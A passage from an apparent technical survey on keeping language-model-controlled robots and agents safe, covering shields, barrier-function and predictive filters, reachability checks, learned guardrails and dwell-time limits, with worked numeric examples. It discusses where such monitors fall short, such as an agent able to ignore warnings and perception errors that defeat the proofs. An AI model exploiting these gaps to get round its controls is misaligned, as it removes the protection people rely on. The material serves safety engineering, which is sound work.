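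Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household tasks, while the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as without monitoring. Stopping the agent under a strict threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. The agent can ignore a warning, so warnings don't enforce a limit. The monitor's estimate is also based on the agent's usual past behaviour, so it may be wrong after an update to the language model. Each check starts from the current state and leaves out earlier risks, so ten independent tasks could each pass with an estimated 91% chance of staying safe, although the chance of completing all ten safely would be only 39%. On the ward, such a monitor could warn the nurse early, but a separate shield should enforce the risk budget.

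## Correcting continuous commands

A shield works with a list of actions, but a speed or a steering angle can take any value in a range. If a language model outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second where only 0.6 is safe, software can lower the speed to 0.6 instead of blocking the command. A safety filter adjusts each command only as much as safety requires. A simpler approach limits the size of the model's contribution, whatever the robot is doing.

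### A clipped correction

The verified controller stays in charge, and the model may add a correction to its command. Software clips the correction, which means cutting it off at a maximum size:

$$u = u_{\text{verified}} + \text{clip}(\delta, -c, c)$$

where $\delta$ is the correction the model requests and $c$ is the largest it can get. With $c = 0.1$ m/s, the model can never change the speed by more than 0.1 m/s. This alone proves nothing about safety, because small corrections add up. If the verified controller is holding the robot still beside a bed, a constant correction of 0.1 m/s moves it 6 metres in a minute.

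A controller that reacts to its surroundings only partly resists such a push. Suppose the robot must stay 0.5 metres from a wall, and its controller approaches at 0.4 m/s for each metre left before that limit, so on its own the robot slows down and never crosses it. If the model always adds 0.1 m/s towards the wall, the robot stops where the controller's own command is -0.1 m/s, which is 0.25 metres past the limit. A correction of 0.2 m/s would take it to the wall.

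*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbance may push the robot out of its original safe set, but under certain conditions the robot stays within a relaxed version of that set. Engineers can therefore treat the correction as a disturbance of size $c$ and prove that the controller tolerates it. In this example, a controller set to keep the robot 0.75 metres from the wall still keeps it at least 0.5 metres away under the worst correction of 0.1 m/s.

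*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) gives the conditions a correction must meet for a certified controller to keep its guarantee. From every state in the certified region, the combined command must stay within the actuators' limits and lead to another state in the region. It must also preserve a fixed share of the certified controller's progress towards its target. The corrections come from a neural network that initially adds nothing to the command, and each training update must pass a safety check. When a malicious expert supplied the training examples, the method rejected the unsafe updates.

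However, the check covered selected safety-critical scenarios, while the theorem requires the conditions to hold in every state. A language model would be even harder to check in advance, so it is more practical to check each command just before the robot carries it out.

### The control barrier function filter

The filter needs a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or more where the robot is safe and negative elsewhere. For the robot near the wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus 0.5 metres. The safe set is

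$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

and the robot stays in it as long as $h$ never falls below zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the method back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It is enough that $h$ does not decrease when it equals zero. But a rule that applies only at the limit gives a fast robot no warning. Applying it everywhere would be too strict, because the robot could never move closer to the wall than it already was. A control barrier function uses a condition between these extremes, which in its simplest form is

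$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a rate constant. Far from the wall, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the wall it may fall only slowly, and at the limit not at all. Even if $h$ always fell at the maximum rate, it would shrink exponentially, so

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

and a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

The plant model, without its disturbance term, turns this into a condition on the command. Since $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the chain rule gives

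$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x) \cdot g(x)\,u \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

At each decision, $u$ is the only unknown. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command meets the condition. Ames and colleagues state the main theorem, that a controller keeps the robot in the safe set if it always picks such a command and its commands do not jump between neighbouring states. If an unexpected push takes the robot slightly outside the set, meeting the same condition brings it back.

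The filter then finds the allowed command nearest to the one the model requested:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above}$$

Computers solve this kind of problem very quickly. If the request already meets the condition, it is itself the nearest allowed command, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Du and Chan describe such a filter as the core mechanism for adjusting or overriding a language model's commands before they reach the machine.

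Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, $\gamma$ is 0.4 per second, and $u$ is the speed towards the wall. Then $h = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and $\dot{h} = -u$, so the condition becomes

$$-u \ge -0.4 \times 1.5, \quad \text{or} \quad u \le 0.6$$

The model requests 1.5 m/s, and the filter lowers this to 0.6 m/s. The allowed speed falls as the robot approaches:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest speed towards the wall |
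|---|---|---|
| 4.25 m | 3.75 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

This is cautious. Going from 2 metres to 0.6 metres from the wall takes the robot at least 6.8 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed as fast as the filter requires. A robot that reaches the 4.25-metre mark at 1.5 m/s has to slow by 0.6 m/s² at first and more gently after that, which is realistic. But if an obstacle appears 2 metres ahead, the robot would have to drop to 0.6 m/s instantly. Where the limit on acceleration matters, engineers let the filter set the acceleration and include the stopping distance in $h$. The filter must also run often enough, because at 0.6 m/s the robot covers the remaining 1.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, and a longer gap between updates could take it past the limit.

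The safe command numerically closest to the model's request may not be the one that best serves the request's purpose. If the model requests 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter lowers the speed towards the wall to 0.6 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The robot then heads about 40 degrees away from the direct line to the wall instead of 18. If its destination is straight behind the wall, it slowly approaches the limit and stays there, because the barrier condition guarantees safety but not progress.

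### Predictive filters

For a complicated machine, engineers may not be able to find a suitable $h$. A predictive filter instead looks for a safe continuation each time the model requests a command. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) computes a plan of $N$ commands by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{model}}\|^2$$

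with three requirements. The plan must follow the plant model, keep every state and command within its limits, and end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The machine carries out only $u_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step.

The filter passes the model's command unchanged if a safe plan can begin with it. Otherwise, the filter picks the command closest to the model's that can begin a safe plan. If the filter finds no safe plan, the machine follows the rest of the last safe plan it found. Black-Box Simplex uses the same fallback, but it can only accept or reject a command, not adjust it.

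In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), a car's command is safe if some path from the resulting state stays inside the track boundaries and reaches the terminal set. The car can therefore enter a bend fast if it can still get through the bend without leaving the track.

A predictive filter can be much more permissive than the barrier function in the example. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. It brakes at 1 m/s² and gets a new command every 0.1 seconds. Keeping its speed for one more period and then stopping takes 1.275 metres. The limit is 1.5 metres away, so the filter allows 1.5 m/s, where the barrier function allowed 0.6 m/s.

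That freedom makes the plant model more important. If a wet floor halves the braking power, stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 2.25 metres, and the robot hits the wall. Stopping from 0.6 m/s takes only 0.36 metres. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) allows for modelling errors by planning with a "tube", a band around the predicted path that contains every deviation the errors could cause. The band must be wide enough to cover the effect of a wet floor, so a filter with realistic error bounds has to rule out some of the extra speed.

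### Reachability checks

A reachability check computes the states that a plan could lead to and rejects the plan if any of them is unsafe. The computed set must include every state the plan could actually reach. It may also include others, which makes the check stricter but not less safe.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* applied this to a robot that GPT-4o steered directly. The prompt gave the model the robot's position and heading, its laser range readings and the distance to the goal. GPT-4o replied with a three-step plan of forward speeds and turning rates. The filter relied on 600 steps of noisy data that the researchers had recorded in an empty space, rather than on equations for the robot's motion. It added allowances for noise and for gaps in the data.

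If the reachable set touched an obstacle, the filter adjusted the commands a little at a time in the direction that moved the set away, then checked the new plan. If the filter ran out of time, the robot followed its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop. The proof uses the same induction as Black-Box Simplex.

The theorem assumes that obstacles stand still during a run, that the robot senses all of them instantly, that the noise stays within known bounds, and that the robot can brake to a stop in a known number of steps. The data must also cover the robot's behaviour well enough to bound how sharply that behaviour can vary.

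The simulated robot had no collisions in any of the tested settings, though the study does not say how many runs it made. The checks took longer with more obstacles and longer plans:

| Obstacles | 3-step plan | 5-step plan | 10-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

GPT-4o was the slower part because usage limits kept it to about 1.5 plans a second. The filter let the robot pass within 0.1 metres of obstacles. A comparison filter that checked only one step ahead needed a distance of 0.5 metres and still allowed some collisions.

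The filter could not make the model drive well, and with some prompts GPT-4o failed to plan at all. The researchers also told the model to choose speeds of at least 0.1 m/s because it otherwise tended to answer with zero, though the filter could still stop the robot. In a physical test, a small car avoided several boxes and reached its goal, but ten motion-capture cameras tracked its exact position. A ward has moving people and no such cameras, so the theorem would not apply there without further work.

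### Constraints that a model infers from the scene

A laser scanner can detect a wet floor sign only as a thin obstacle, but the danger is the floor around it. Several systems therefore use a language model to decide where the robot may go and a conventional filter to enforce the decision.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CORE, built by some of the researchers behind RoboGuard. A vision-language model writes rules from the camera image, such as "around the wet floor sign" (unsafe) or "on the floor" (safe). An image-segmentation model finds the matching pixels, and depth readings place them on a floor map with 20-centimetre cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half the observations of it were safe. The function $h$ is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and a barrier function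 filter keeps the robot inside that area.

In half of 60 simulated runs, the robot's ordinary controller headed for a hazard, such as an area behind a line of traffic cones. CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of these runs. Rules that a language model had written before the robot saw the place did so in 16.6%, and a filter that only avoided obstacles did so in none. CORE also let the robot finish 96.6% of the harmless tasks. On a physical four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs.

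CORE sometimes failed because the vision-language model detected a hazard too late, and sometimes because the system put the hazard in the wrong place on the map. None of the failures came from the barrier function filter. The vision-language model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about 4 metres in that time.

CORE also comes with a theorem about perception, which is unusual. In the tested set-up, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of trips avoid every unsafe area, including those the model fails to detect, so up to one trip in ten could still enter one. The guarantee relies on a lower bound on how often the model detects a hazard at each distance. This bound came from 100 images, on which the model described unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. The bound is deliberately cautious because a sign that is hard to see in one image is probably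 hard to see in the next. If the ward looks different from the test images, the 90% figure may not hold.

The gap between the proof and what perception delivers is wider in AEGIS, the filter for robot arms. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the arm's hand never hits the obstacle if the system picks the right obstacle and fully encloses it in a computed ellipsoid. In 1,600 simulated episodes, AEGIS avoided all collisions in 77.9% when the arm could only shift its hand, and in 68.9% when it could also rotate the hand. Without the filter, the rates were 18.7% and 17.1%.

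Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception. The vision-language model named the wrong object, the system located the object badly, or the software discarded so many depth points that the object looked smaller than it was. The rest of the arm could also hit things, because the theorem covers only the hand. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that its controlling model had rarely seen in training, where the model behaved erratically and failed the task. Still, tasks succeeded more often with the filter than without it, partly because the arm no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the objects it needed.

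*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues) uses GPT-4o to find dangers that depend on what the arm is holding. For example, the arm may carry a dry sponge above a laptop, but not a cup of water. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. Most of its mistakes would therefore restrict the arm needlessly, which is safer than missing a real danger.

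With the filter on, a physical arm broke no constraints in 40 trajectories that a person steered remotely. With a filter for collisions only, it violated constraints 65% of the time while carrying water near books. These results count only violations of constraints the system had generated, so they would miss any danger that GPT-4o missed. The filter also treats the rule against tilting the cup as a penalty to weigh against other aims, so it made the arm rotate much less but did not forbid a spill.

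*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) starts from spoken-style instructions, such as a nurse telling a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. GPT-4o fills in a form with the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. It did this correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. A predictive filter then searches randomly varied sequences of commands for the one with the largest safety margin.

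The filter may miss a safe sequence and looks only a short way ahead, so Feng and colleagues say it does not formally guarantee safety at every later step. In simulation, with perfect sensors and nothing else moving, the robot obeyed every vague instruction, such as to be extra careful near stairs, but it reached its goal in only 60% of those runs. In the others it ran out of time, either because the system marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planner.

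| System | What the filter guarantees | What depends on models and perception |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | The robot stays inside the area marked as safe | Noticing the hazard in time and placing it correctly on the map |
| AEGIS | The hand stays outside the obstacle's ellipsoid | Choosing the right obstacle and enclosing all of it |
| Brunke and colleagues | The hand stays out of the marked regions | Naming the objects, mapping them and listing the dangers |
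| Feng and colleagues | No formal guarantee for later steps | Understanding the instruction and finding the object |

In CORE, the vision-language model also identifies which areas are safe, so a mistake could allow the robot into a dangerous one. Feng and colleagues keep ordinary collision avoidance in force and add the language-based constraints to it. This approach suits the ward robot, whose model may only add constraints. If the model missed a wet floor sign, the robot would lack the extra protection but still avoid obstacles that its laser scanner can detect.

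*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter in advance that takes the constraint as an additional input, so it can adapt to a new instruction without recomputing anything. But the filter is itself a learned component, so engineers would have to show separately that it enforces the constraint.

### Learned guardrails for digital tasks

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extend safety filters to agents that work with text. They define failure by outcomes instead of words. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the margin $\ell$ is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the best margin the agent can still maintain:

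$$V = \max_{\text{policy}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$. If $V$ is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. An ideal filter lets an action through if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes the action that preserves the most margin.

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for open-ended text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. In a driving task, the model read a description of the obstacles and chose which way to steer. When the model's fallback policy did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5%. A guardrail with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2%, so relying on text instead lowered the success rate by about eight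 percentage points.

Without access to the models' internals, the same guardrail also improved the success of three different language-model drivers. A classifier that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash did much worse, even with a good fallback policy, because it raised the alarm too late for recovery. Shields look several steps ahead to avoid this problem.

The shopping agent could remove at most five items before checkout, so it had to choose them well. The guardrail brought seven of eight carts under budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and the untrained Llama model brought five under budget. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the training helped.

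These guardrails use the same mathematics as safety filters but lack their proofs. They are trained by reinforcement learning without a plant model, for which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantee. The driving guardrail recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover. It also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes and must be retrained for each new safety rule.

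The shop's software could enforce a hard budget limit much more simply by refusing any checkout above $50. With that rule alone, the user would get nothing whenever the agent chose the wrong items to remove, so the learned guardrail would still help complete the purchase.

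## Letting the model set controller parameters

A language model can set a controller's weights, references or margins, such as the distance to keep from people, instead of choosing commands that a safety filter then corrects. The controller still computes every command, so it doesn't have to wait for the model. The ward robot works this way, so its proof has to cover every permitted value of these parameters and every change between values.

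### A caution score with a cap

Chen and Chandra's system, AlphaAdj, uses a barrier function filter as its controller. The filter applies the same condition as before, with $\alpha$ as the rate constant and $h$ as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the combined radius of robot and obstacle. The vision-language model influences only $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ lets the robot approach the obstacle faster.

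The model gets a camera image and a prompt asking how strongly the robot should yield to what is visible. It gets no distances or speeds. The caution score is the weighted average of digits mentioned earlier, where each digit's weight is the probability $M(d)$ that the model's next token is the digit $d$:

$$s = \frac{1}{10}\,\frac{\sum_d d\,M(d)}{\sum_d M(d)}$$

If the model gives 50% to the digit 4, 30% to 5 and 20% to 6, the score is 0.47. Dividing by the total probability on digits discards any probability on other tokens, so a model that was very unlikely to answer with a digit would still produce a normal-looking score. Engineers could reject a score when that total is low.

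Distance and speed alone determine the cap on $\alpha$. With $m$ metres of clearance (counted as 1.5 if there is more) and a forward speed of $v$ metres per second, the cap is

$$\alpha_{\text{cap}} = \frac{0.20 + 0.40\,(m/1.5)^2}{1 + v/0.5}$$

but never less than 0.20. At 1.5 metres and the top speed of 0.5 m/s, this gives 0.60/2, or 0.30. The lowest permitted $\alpha$ is 0.10, so the model can only choose between 0.10 and 0.30. Within about 1.06 metres at top speed, the cap is 0.20 and the range is half as wide.

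A smooth curve converts the score into a value in this range. The table shows the results for some of the scores Chen and Chandra measured. The speeds are for an assumed combined radius of 0.8 metres.

| What the camera shows | Score | $\alpha$ when the cap is 0.30 | Highest speed straight towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that calls for caution | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 m/s |
| Cardboard box | 0.357 | 0.22 | 0.23 m/s |
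| Cart | 0.470 | 0.17 | 0.17 m/s |
| One person | 0.513 | 0.14 | 0.15 m/s |
| Hospital bed | 0.553 | 0.13 | 0.13 m/s |
| Three people across the path | 0.607 | 0.10 | 0.11 m/s |

For stationary obstacles, the barrier proof holds for every score and every change of score. Since $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.60, $h$ can't fall faster than it would with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.60, which would still keep it above zero. The proof assumes the robot knows where the obstacles are and can change its velocity as fast as the filter requires.

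The score describes the whole scene, but the software attaches it to the obstacle with the smallest $h$. If the camera turns away while the robot drives around a person, the software keeps the score for that person. The score still expires after 1.8 seconds, and in the example above, returning to the cap would roughly double the permitted approach speed.

### What the extra caution achieved

The clearance was 1.546 metres around the person and 1.141 metres around the harmless object, a difference of 0.405 metres. The cap alone left 0.963 metres around both. The path past the harmless object was 1.4% longer than with the cap alone, compared with 5.0% longer for a fixed, cautious $\alpha$ that left comparable room for a person.

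AlphaAdj's average round trip was 0.158 seconds, compared with 1.75 and 9.07 seconds for two earlier navigation systems. Unlike AlphaAdj, those systems waited for each answer.

The cap alone led to collisions with people who crossed the robot's path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s. In the same simulations, AlphaAdj avoided collisions at crossing speeds up to 0.85 m/s. In another test, a person stood still until the robot was 1.7 metres from its starting point, then set off at 0.4 m/s. AlphaAdj avoided the person in every trial, but the cap alone did not. In a cluttered warehouse, the robot hit the person in every trial with the cap alone and with two other adaptive controllers, but never with AlphaAdj.

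These tests show that extra room can prevent a collision, but they don't show how often it would do so on a ward. Chen and Chandra don't report the number of trials. For the test in which a person suddenly started moving, they highlight conditions in which AlphaAdj succeeded and the others failed.

When the model gives a score of zero, indicating no need for caution, $\alpha$ equals the cap and AlphaAdj reduces to the geometry-only controller, which hit people in some of these tests.

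Chen and Chandra's barrier condition includes the robot's motion but not the obstacle's. The ward robot's clearance formula allows for people moving at up to $V$. A similar allowance in the barrier condition would protect people even when the model misses them, and any cautious settings from the model would then add to a baseline that is already safe.

A better model could use more of the same range. On five pairs of images, the average gap between the scores for a person and an object was 0.14 with the small model and 0.80 with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was too slow to use while driving, but engineers could replace the small model with a faster successor without changing the cap.

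### Weights in a predictive controller

A predictive controller ranks possible plans by a weighted sum of penalties for things such as delay and sharp turns. Changing the weights can change which plan ranks best, but if safety is a hard constraint, the weights don't affect which plans are permitted.

Suppose the ward robot is 2 metres from a wall, where the barrier function limits its speed to 0.6 m/s. Within that limit, the controller picks the speed $v$ that minimises

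$$a(1-v)^2 + b\,v^2$$

where $a$ is the weight on reaching 1 m/s and $b$ is the weight on going gently. Without the limit, the best speed would be $a/(a+b)$. Equal weights give 0.5 m/s. If $a$ is nine times $b$, the formula gives 0.9 m/s, but the constraint holds the robot to 0.6. If $b$ is 99 times $a$, the robot moves at 0.01 m/s and takes 100 seconds to travel a metre. The safety limit holds in all three cases, but the last robot is useless.

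*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini sets the controller weights for a simulated car. When a passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy" or "I am running late", the model replies with a target speed and six weights, each a whole number from 1 to 10, for speed, acceleration, steering angle, steering rate, lane position and collision risk. The controller samples many plans, simulates them, and averages them, with better-scoring plans counting for much more.

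The controller treats collision avoidance as part of the cost, not as a hard constraint. A plan's cost rises with its estimated collision probability, and the language model can adjust the weight on this term. If the probability is above 5%, the controller adds a very high penalty that the model can't change. But if every sampled plan is above 5%, they all receive the same penalty, so it no longer affects which plan the controller chooses.

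In one simulation, a plausible description produced dangerous weights. The car had to let another vehicle pass and then merge. The researchers gave the model a description that fitted only the end of the manoeuvre, with the car already in the lane, the path clear, and no immediate collision risk. With the resulting weights, the car accelerated too early and crashed. With a description that put safety first, it yielded safely but was slow to speed up afterwards. Using each description in the right phase made the merge safe and efficient.

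Limiting the collision weight alone would not have prevented the crash. The software divides each of the model's numbers by their average and multiplies the result by a value that experts chose. In the crash, the collision weight was exactly the experts' value of 100, but the model had raised the weight on speed by 40% and lowered the penalty on acceleration by 40%. The permitted numbers allow much larger changes and can produce a collision weight anywhere from about 12 to 400.

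The passenger must approve a plain-language description of the change before new weights take effect. This can catch a misunderstood request, but the passenger never sees the numbers, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that a model's explanations may not be faithful. Even an accurate description of the weights may not predict how the car will ride. After the passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", the car's average acceleration was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 m/s² after the passenger asked for normal driving. The ride was no smoother by this measure, though the difference is small and may come from the surrounding traffic.

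### Settings that describe the world

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model configure the controller of a simulated car on roads with unknown friction, including both settings that reflect a preference and settings that describe a fact. The model chooses how far the car may stray from the lane's centre (3, 5 or 10 metres), an initial friction estimate (0.3, 0.5 or 0.9), how uncertain that estimate is (two options) and how noisy the friction measurements are (two options), which gives 36 combinations.

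The controller estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the car will stay within the chosen distance over a set period, given its current belief about friction. It then permits only commands that meet

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{\text{next}}] - \Psi}{\Delta t} \ge -\gamma\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable risk and $\gamma$ sets how fast spare safety may shrink. This is a barrier condition on a probability. When $\Psi$ is above the target of $1-\epsilon$, it may fall gradually, and when it is below, it must rise on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if $\Psi$ starts above the target and every command meets the condition, its expected value stays at or above the target.

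The theorem concerns the controller's estimate of safety, so a wrong friction estimate can make a dangerous command look acceptable. To test this, the researchers simulated icy roads and had the user say the road seemed dry. The model's initial friction estimates averaged 0.82 to 0.90, while the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35. Across five language models, the car spent 94% to 100% of the time within 3 metres of the lane's centre, compared with 19% to 78% for two other controllers with the same kind of input.

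How quickly measurements correct a wrong initial estimate depends on the initial uncertainty and measurement noise the model sets. Suppose the initial estimate is 0.9 and every measurement is 0.35. If the model assigns high uncertainty to the estimate and low noise to the measurements, a single measurement lowers the estimate to about 0.36. If it assigns low uncertainty and high noise, the estimate is still 0.89 after one measurement and takes 36 measurements to get halfway to 0.35. At one measurement per 0.2-second control step, that takes 7.2 seconds on ice. Engineers should therefore set the sensor's noise level themselves and require a high initial uncertainty for any estimate based on what a user says about the road.

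The certificate's meaning also depends on the lane tolerance the model chooses. With a tolerance of 10 metres, a car could leave its lane and still count as safe. With other choices, the theorem may have no valid starting point. The researchers tested all 36 combinations on three kinds of road, and in 71 of the 108 cases no controller reached a 30% safety probability. They attribute this to starting conditions and requirements that were too strict for any method. Software should check that a new setting is achievable before accepting it.

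### A template for stability proofs

A robot can avoid every wall and still sway from side to side down the corridor. Ruling this out requires a proof of stability. Du and Chan propose treating a wrong parameter setting from the language model as another disturbance.

Suppose the robot is $x$ metres from the corridor's centre line and steers back at 0.5 m/s for each metre of offset, while something pushes it sideways at up to $D$ metres per second. Then

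$$|x(t)| \le |x(0)|\,e^{-0.5t} + \frac{D}{0.5}$$

The effect of the starting position fades, and a push of at most 0.1 m/s can hold the robot no more than 0.2 metres off centre. A system with this kind of bound is *input-to-state stable*.

Du and Chan write the model's setting as the ideal value plus an error $\delta$. If the error changes the command by at most $L|\delta|$, for some constant $L$, then a bounded error acts like a bounded disturbance. The system should then stay near its target, at a distance that grows with the error bound and the time between the model's answers.

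Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" because each system needs its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of the calls. The error bound is the hardest to supply, because a language model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

Enforcing a range can supply the missing bound. If software keeps $\alpha$ between 0.10 and 0.30, the model's choice is never more than 0.20 from the ideal value in that range, however badly the model misreads the scene.

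But the constant $L$ may not exist for every kind of setting. If the model moves the target line 0.1 metres to the side, the steering command changes by 0.05 m/s wherever the robot is. If the model instead changes the gain, the 0.5 in the steering rule, the effect grows with the robot's offset. Lowering the gain by 0.6 makes it negative, and the robot steers away from the line faster and faster. Excluding every gain that is unstable on its own doesn't guarantee stability if the model can change gains while the robot moves.

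### Stable settings that become unstable together

*When control meets large language models* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 proposed three gains for a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. With these gains, the simulated system reached its target in under a second and overshot by about 20%. The review also covers systems in which a model keeps changing the gains during operation. A good response with one set of gains shows only that the system works while those gains stay fixed.

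Lecture slides from TU Delft show how badly changes can go wrong. A system has two state variables and two modes, $\dot{x} = A_1x$ and $\dot{x} = A_2x$, with

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues $-1 \pm 31.6j$. The real part is negative, so the state spirals in to zero if the system stays in either mode. A quarter turn of the spiral takes about 0.05 seconds.

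Start at (1, 0) in the first mode. The spiral is stretched in the vertical direction, so a quarter turn takes the state to about (0, -3.0). Another quarter turn in the same mode would bring it back to (-0.91, 0), closer to zero than where it started. But the second mode's spiral is stretched horizontally, and switching to it at (0, -3.0) takes the state out to (-9.1, 0). Switching every quarter turn always catches the outward part of a spiral:

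| Time | Distance from zero, first mode only | Distance from zero, switching every quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 s | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.10 s | 0.91 | 9.05 |
| 0.15 s | 2.72 | 27.2 |
| 0.20 s | 0.82 | 82.0 |

After one second the distance has grown more than a billionfold. A check of each mode separately would have approved both.

AlphaAdj's barrier proof doesn't have this problem because the same function $h$ works for every permitted $\alpha$. A stability proof can likewise cover all switching if a single measure of distance from the target, called a common Lyapunov function, shrinks in every mode. The two modes above have no such function. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced proofs that use several Lyapunov functions instead, which can establish stability when only some patterns of switching can occur.

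### Minimum dwell times and rate limits

The simplest restriction is a *minimum dwell time*, a period that must pass between one change and the next. In either of the two modes, the distance from zero after $T$ seconds is at most $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-T}$ times what it was at the start. The factor $\sqrt{10}$ covers the worst stretch of the spiral. The distance is certain to shrink between changes if

$$\sqrt{10}\,e^{-T} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad T > \ln\sqrt{10} \approx 1.15 \text{ seconds}$$

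With a dwell time of 2 seconds, at most 43% of the distance remains after each period, whichever modes the model picks. A dwell time based on such a simple bound may be longer than necessary. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) derives tighter bounds for systems with two variables and two modes.

*Adaptive Control* (2024) presents a theorem that a sufficient dwell time always exists if the system is linear and every mode is stable. To find one, engineers give each mode its own Lyapunov function and look for a dwell time after which the next mode's function is sure to be lower than the current mode's function was at the start. A computer can search for these functions efficiently.

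An *average dwell time* permits occasional bursts of changes. As Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, defines it, the number of changes in a period of length $t$ may not exceed

$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ is the allowance for bursts. In the two-mode example, an average of 1.2 seconds still makes the state decay in the end. But if $N_0$ is 10, ten quick changes could first make the state about 60,000 times larger, which no real machine would survive. Using the same number as an average can also fail completely. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a bound that guarantees stability as a strict minimum does not do so as an average. A strict minimum is therefore the safer choice for a language model,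 which might change its mind several times in a second.

Dwell times also help with Du and Chan's template. Tanwani presents a 2007 theorem on when a system that switches slowly enough between input-to-state stable modes is itself input-to-state stable. The bound on the model's errors must then be paired with a bound on how often the model changes the settings.

Engineers can also restrict where changes happen. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes another pair of modes that are each stable on their own but unstable under arbitrary switching. The pair becomes stable when the system may switch only in two small regions of the state space, one for each direction of switching.

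A *rate limit* restricts how fast a setting can change, rather than how often. If the ward robot's top speed may rise by at most 0.1 m/s per second, going from 0.2 to 1 m/s takes at least eight seconds. If a linear system is stable at every fixed gain in a closed range, it stays stable as the gains vary within that range, provided they change slowly enough. Engineers have to work out how slow that is.

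Both restrictions can delay protection. If the model has just relaxed a setting and then detects a patient, a two-second wait could be dangerous. Software can instead apply cautious changes immediately and delay only relaxations. In the two-mode example, the wait then has to compensate for two changes, so it must exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 seconds. An expired answer also counts as a change. With a poor connection, AlphaAdj's $\alpha$ could jump between the model's choice and the cap even if the model's choice stayed the same, so the timer has to cover the fallback as well.

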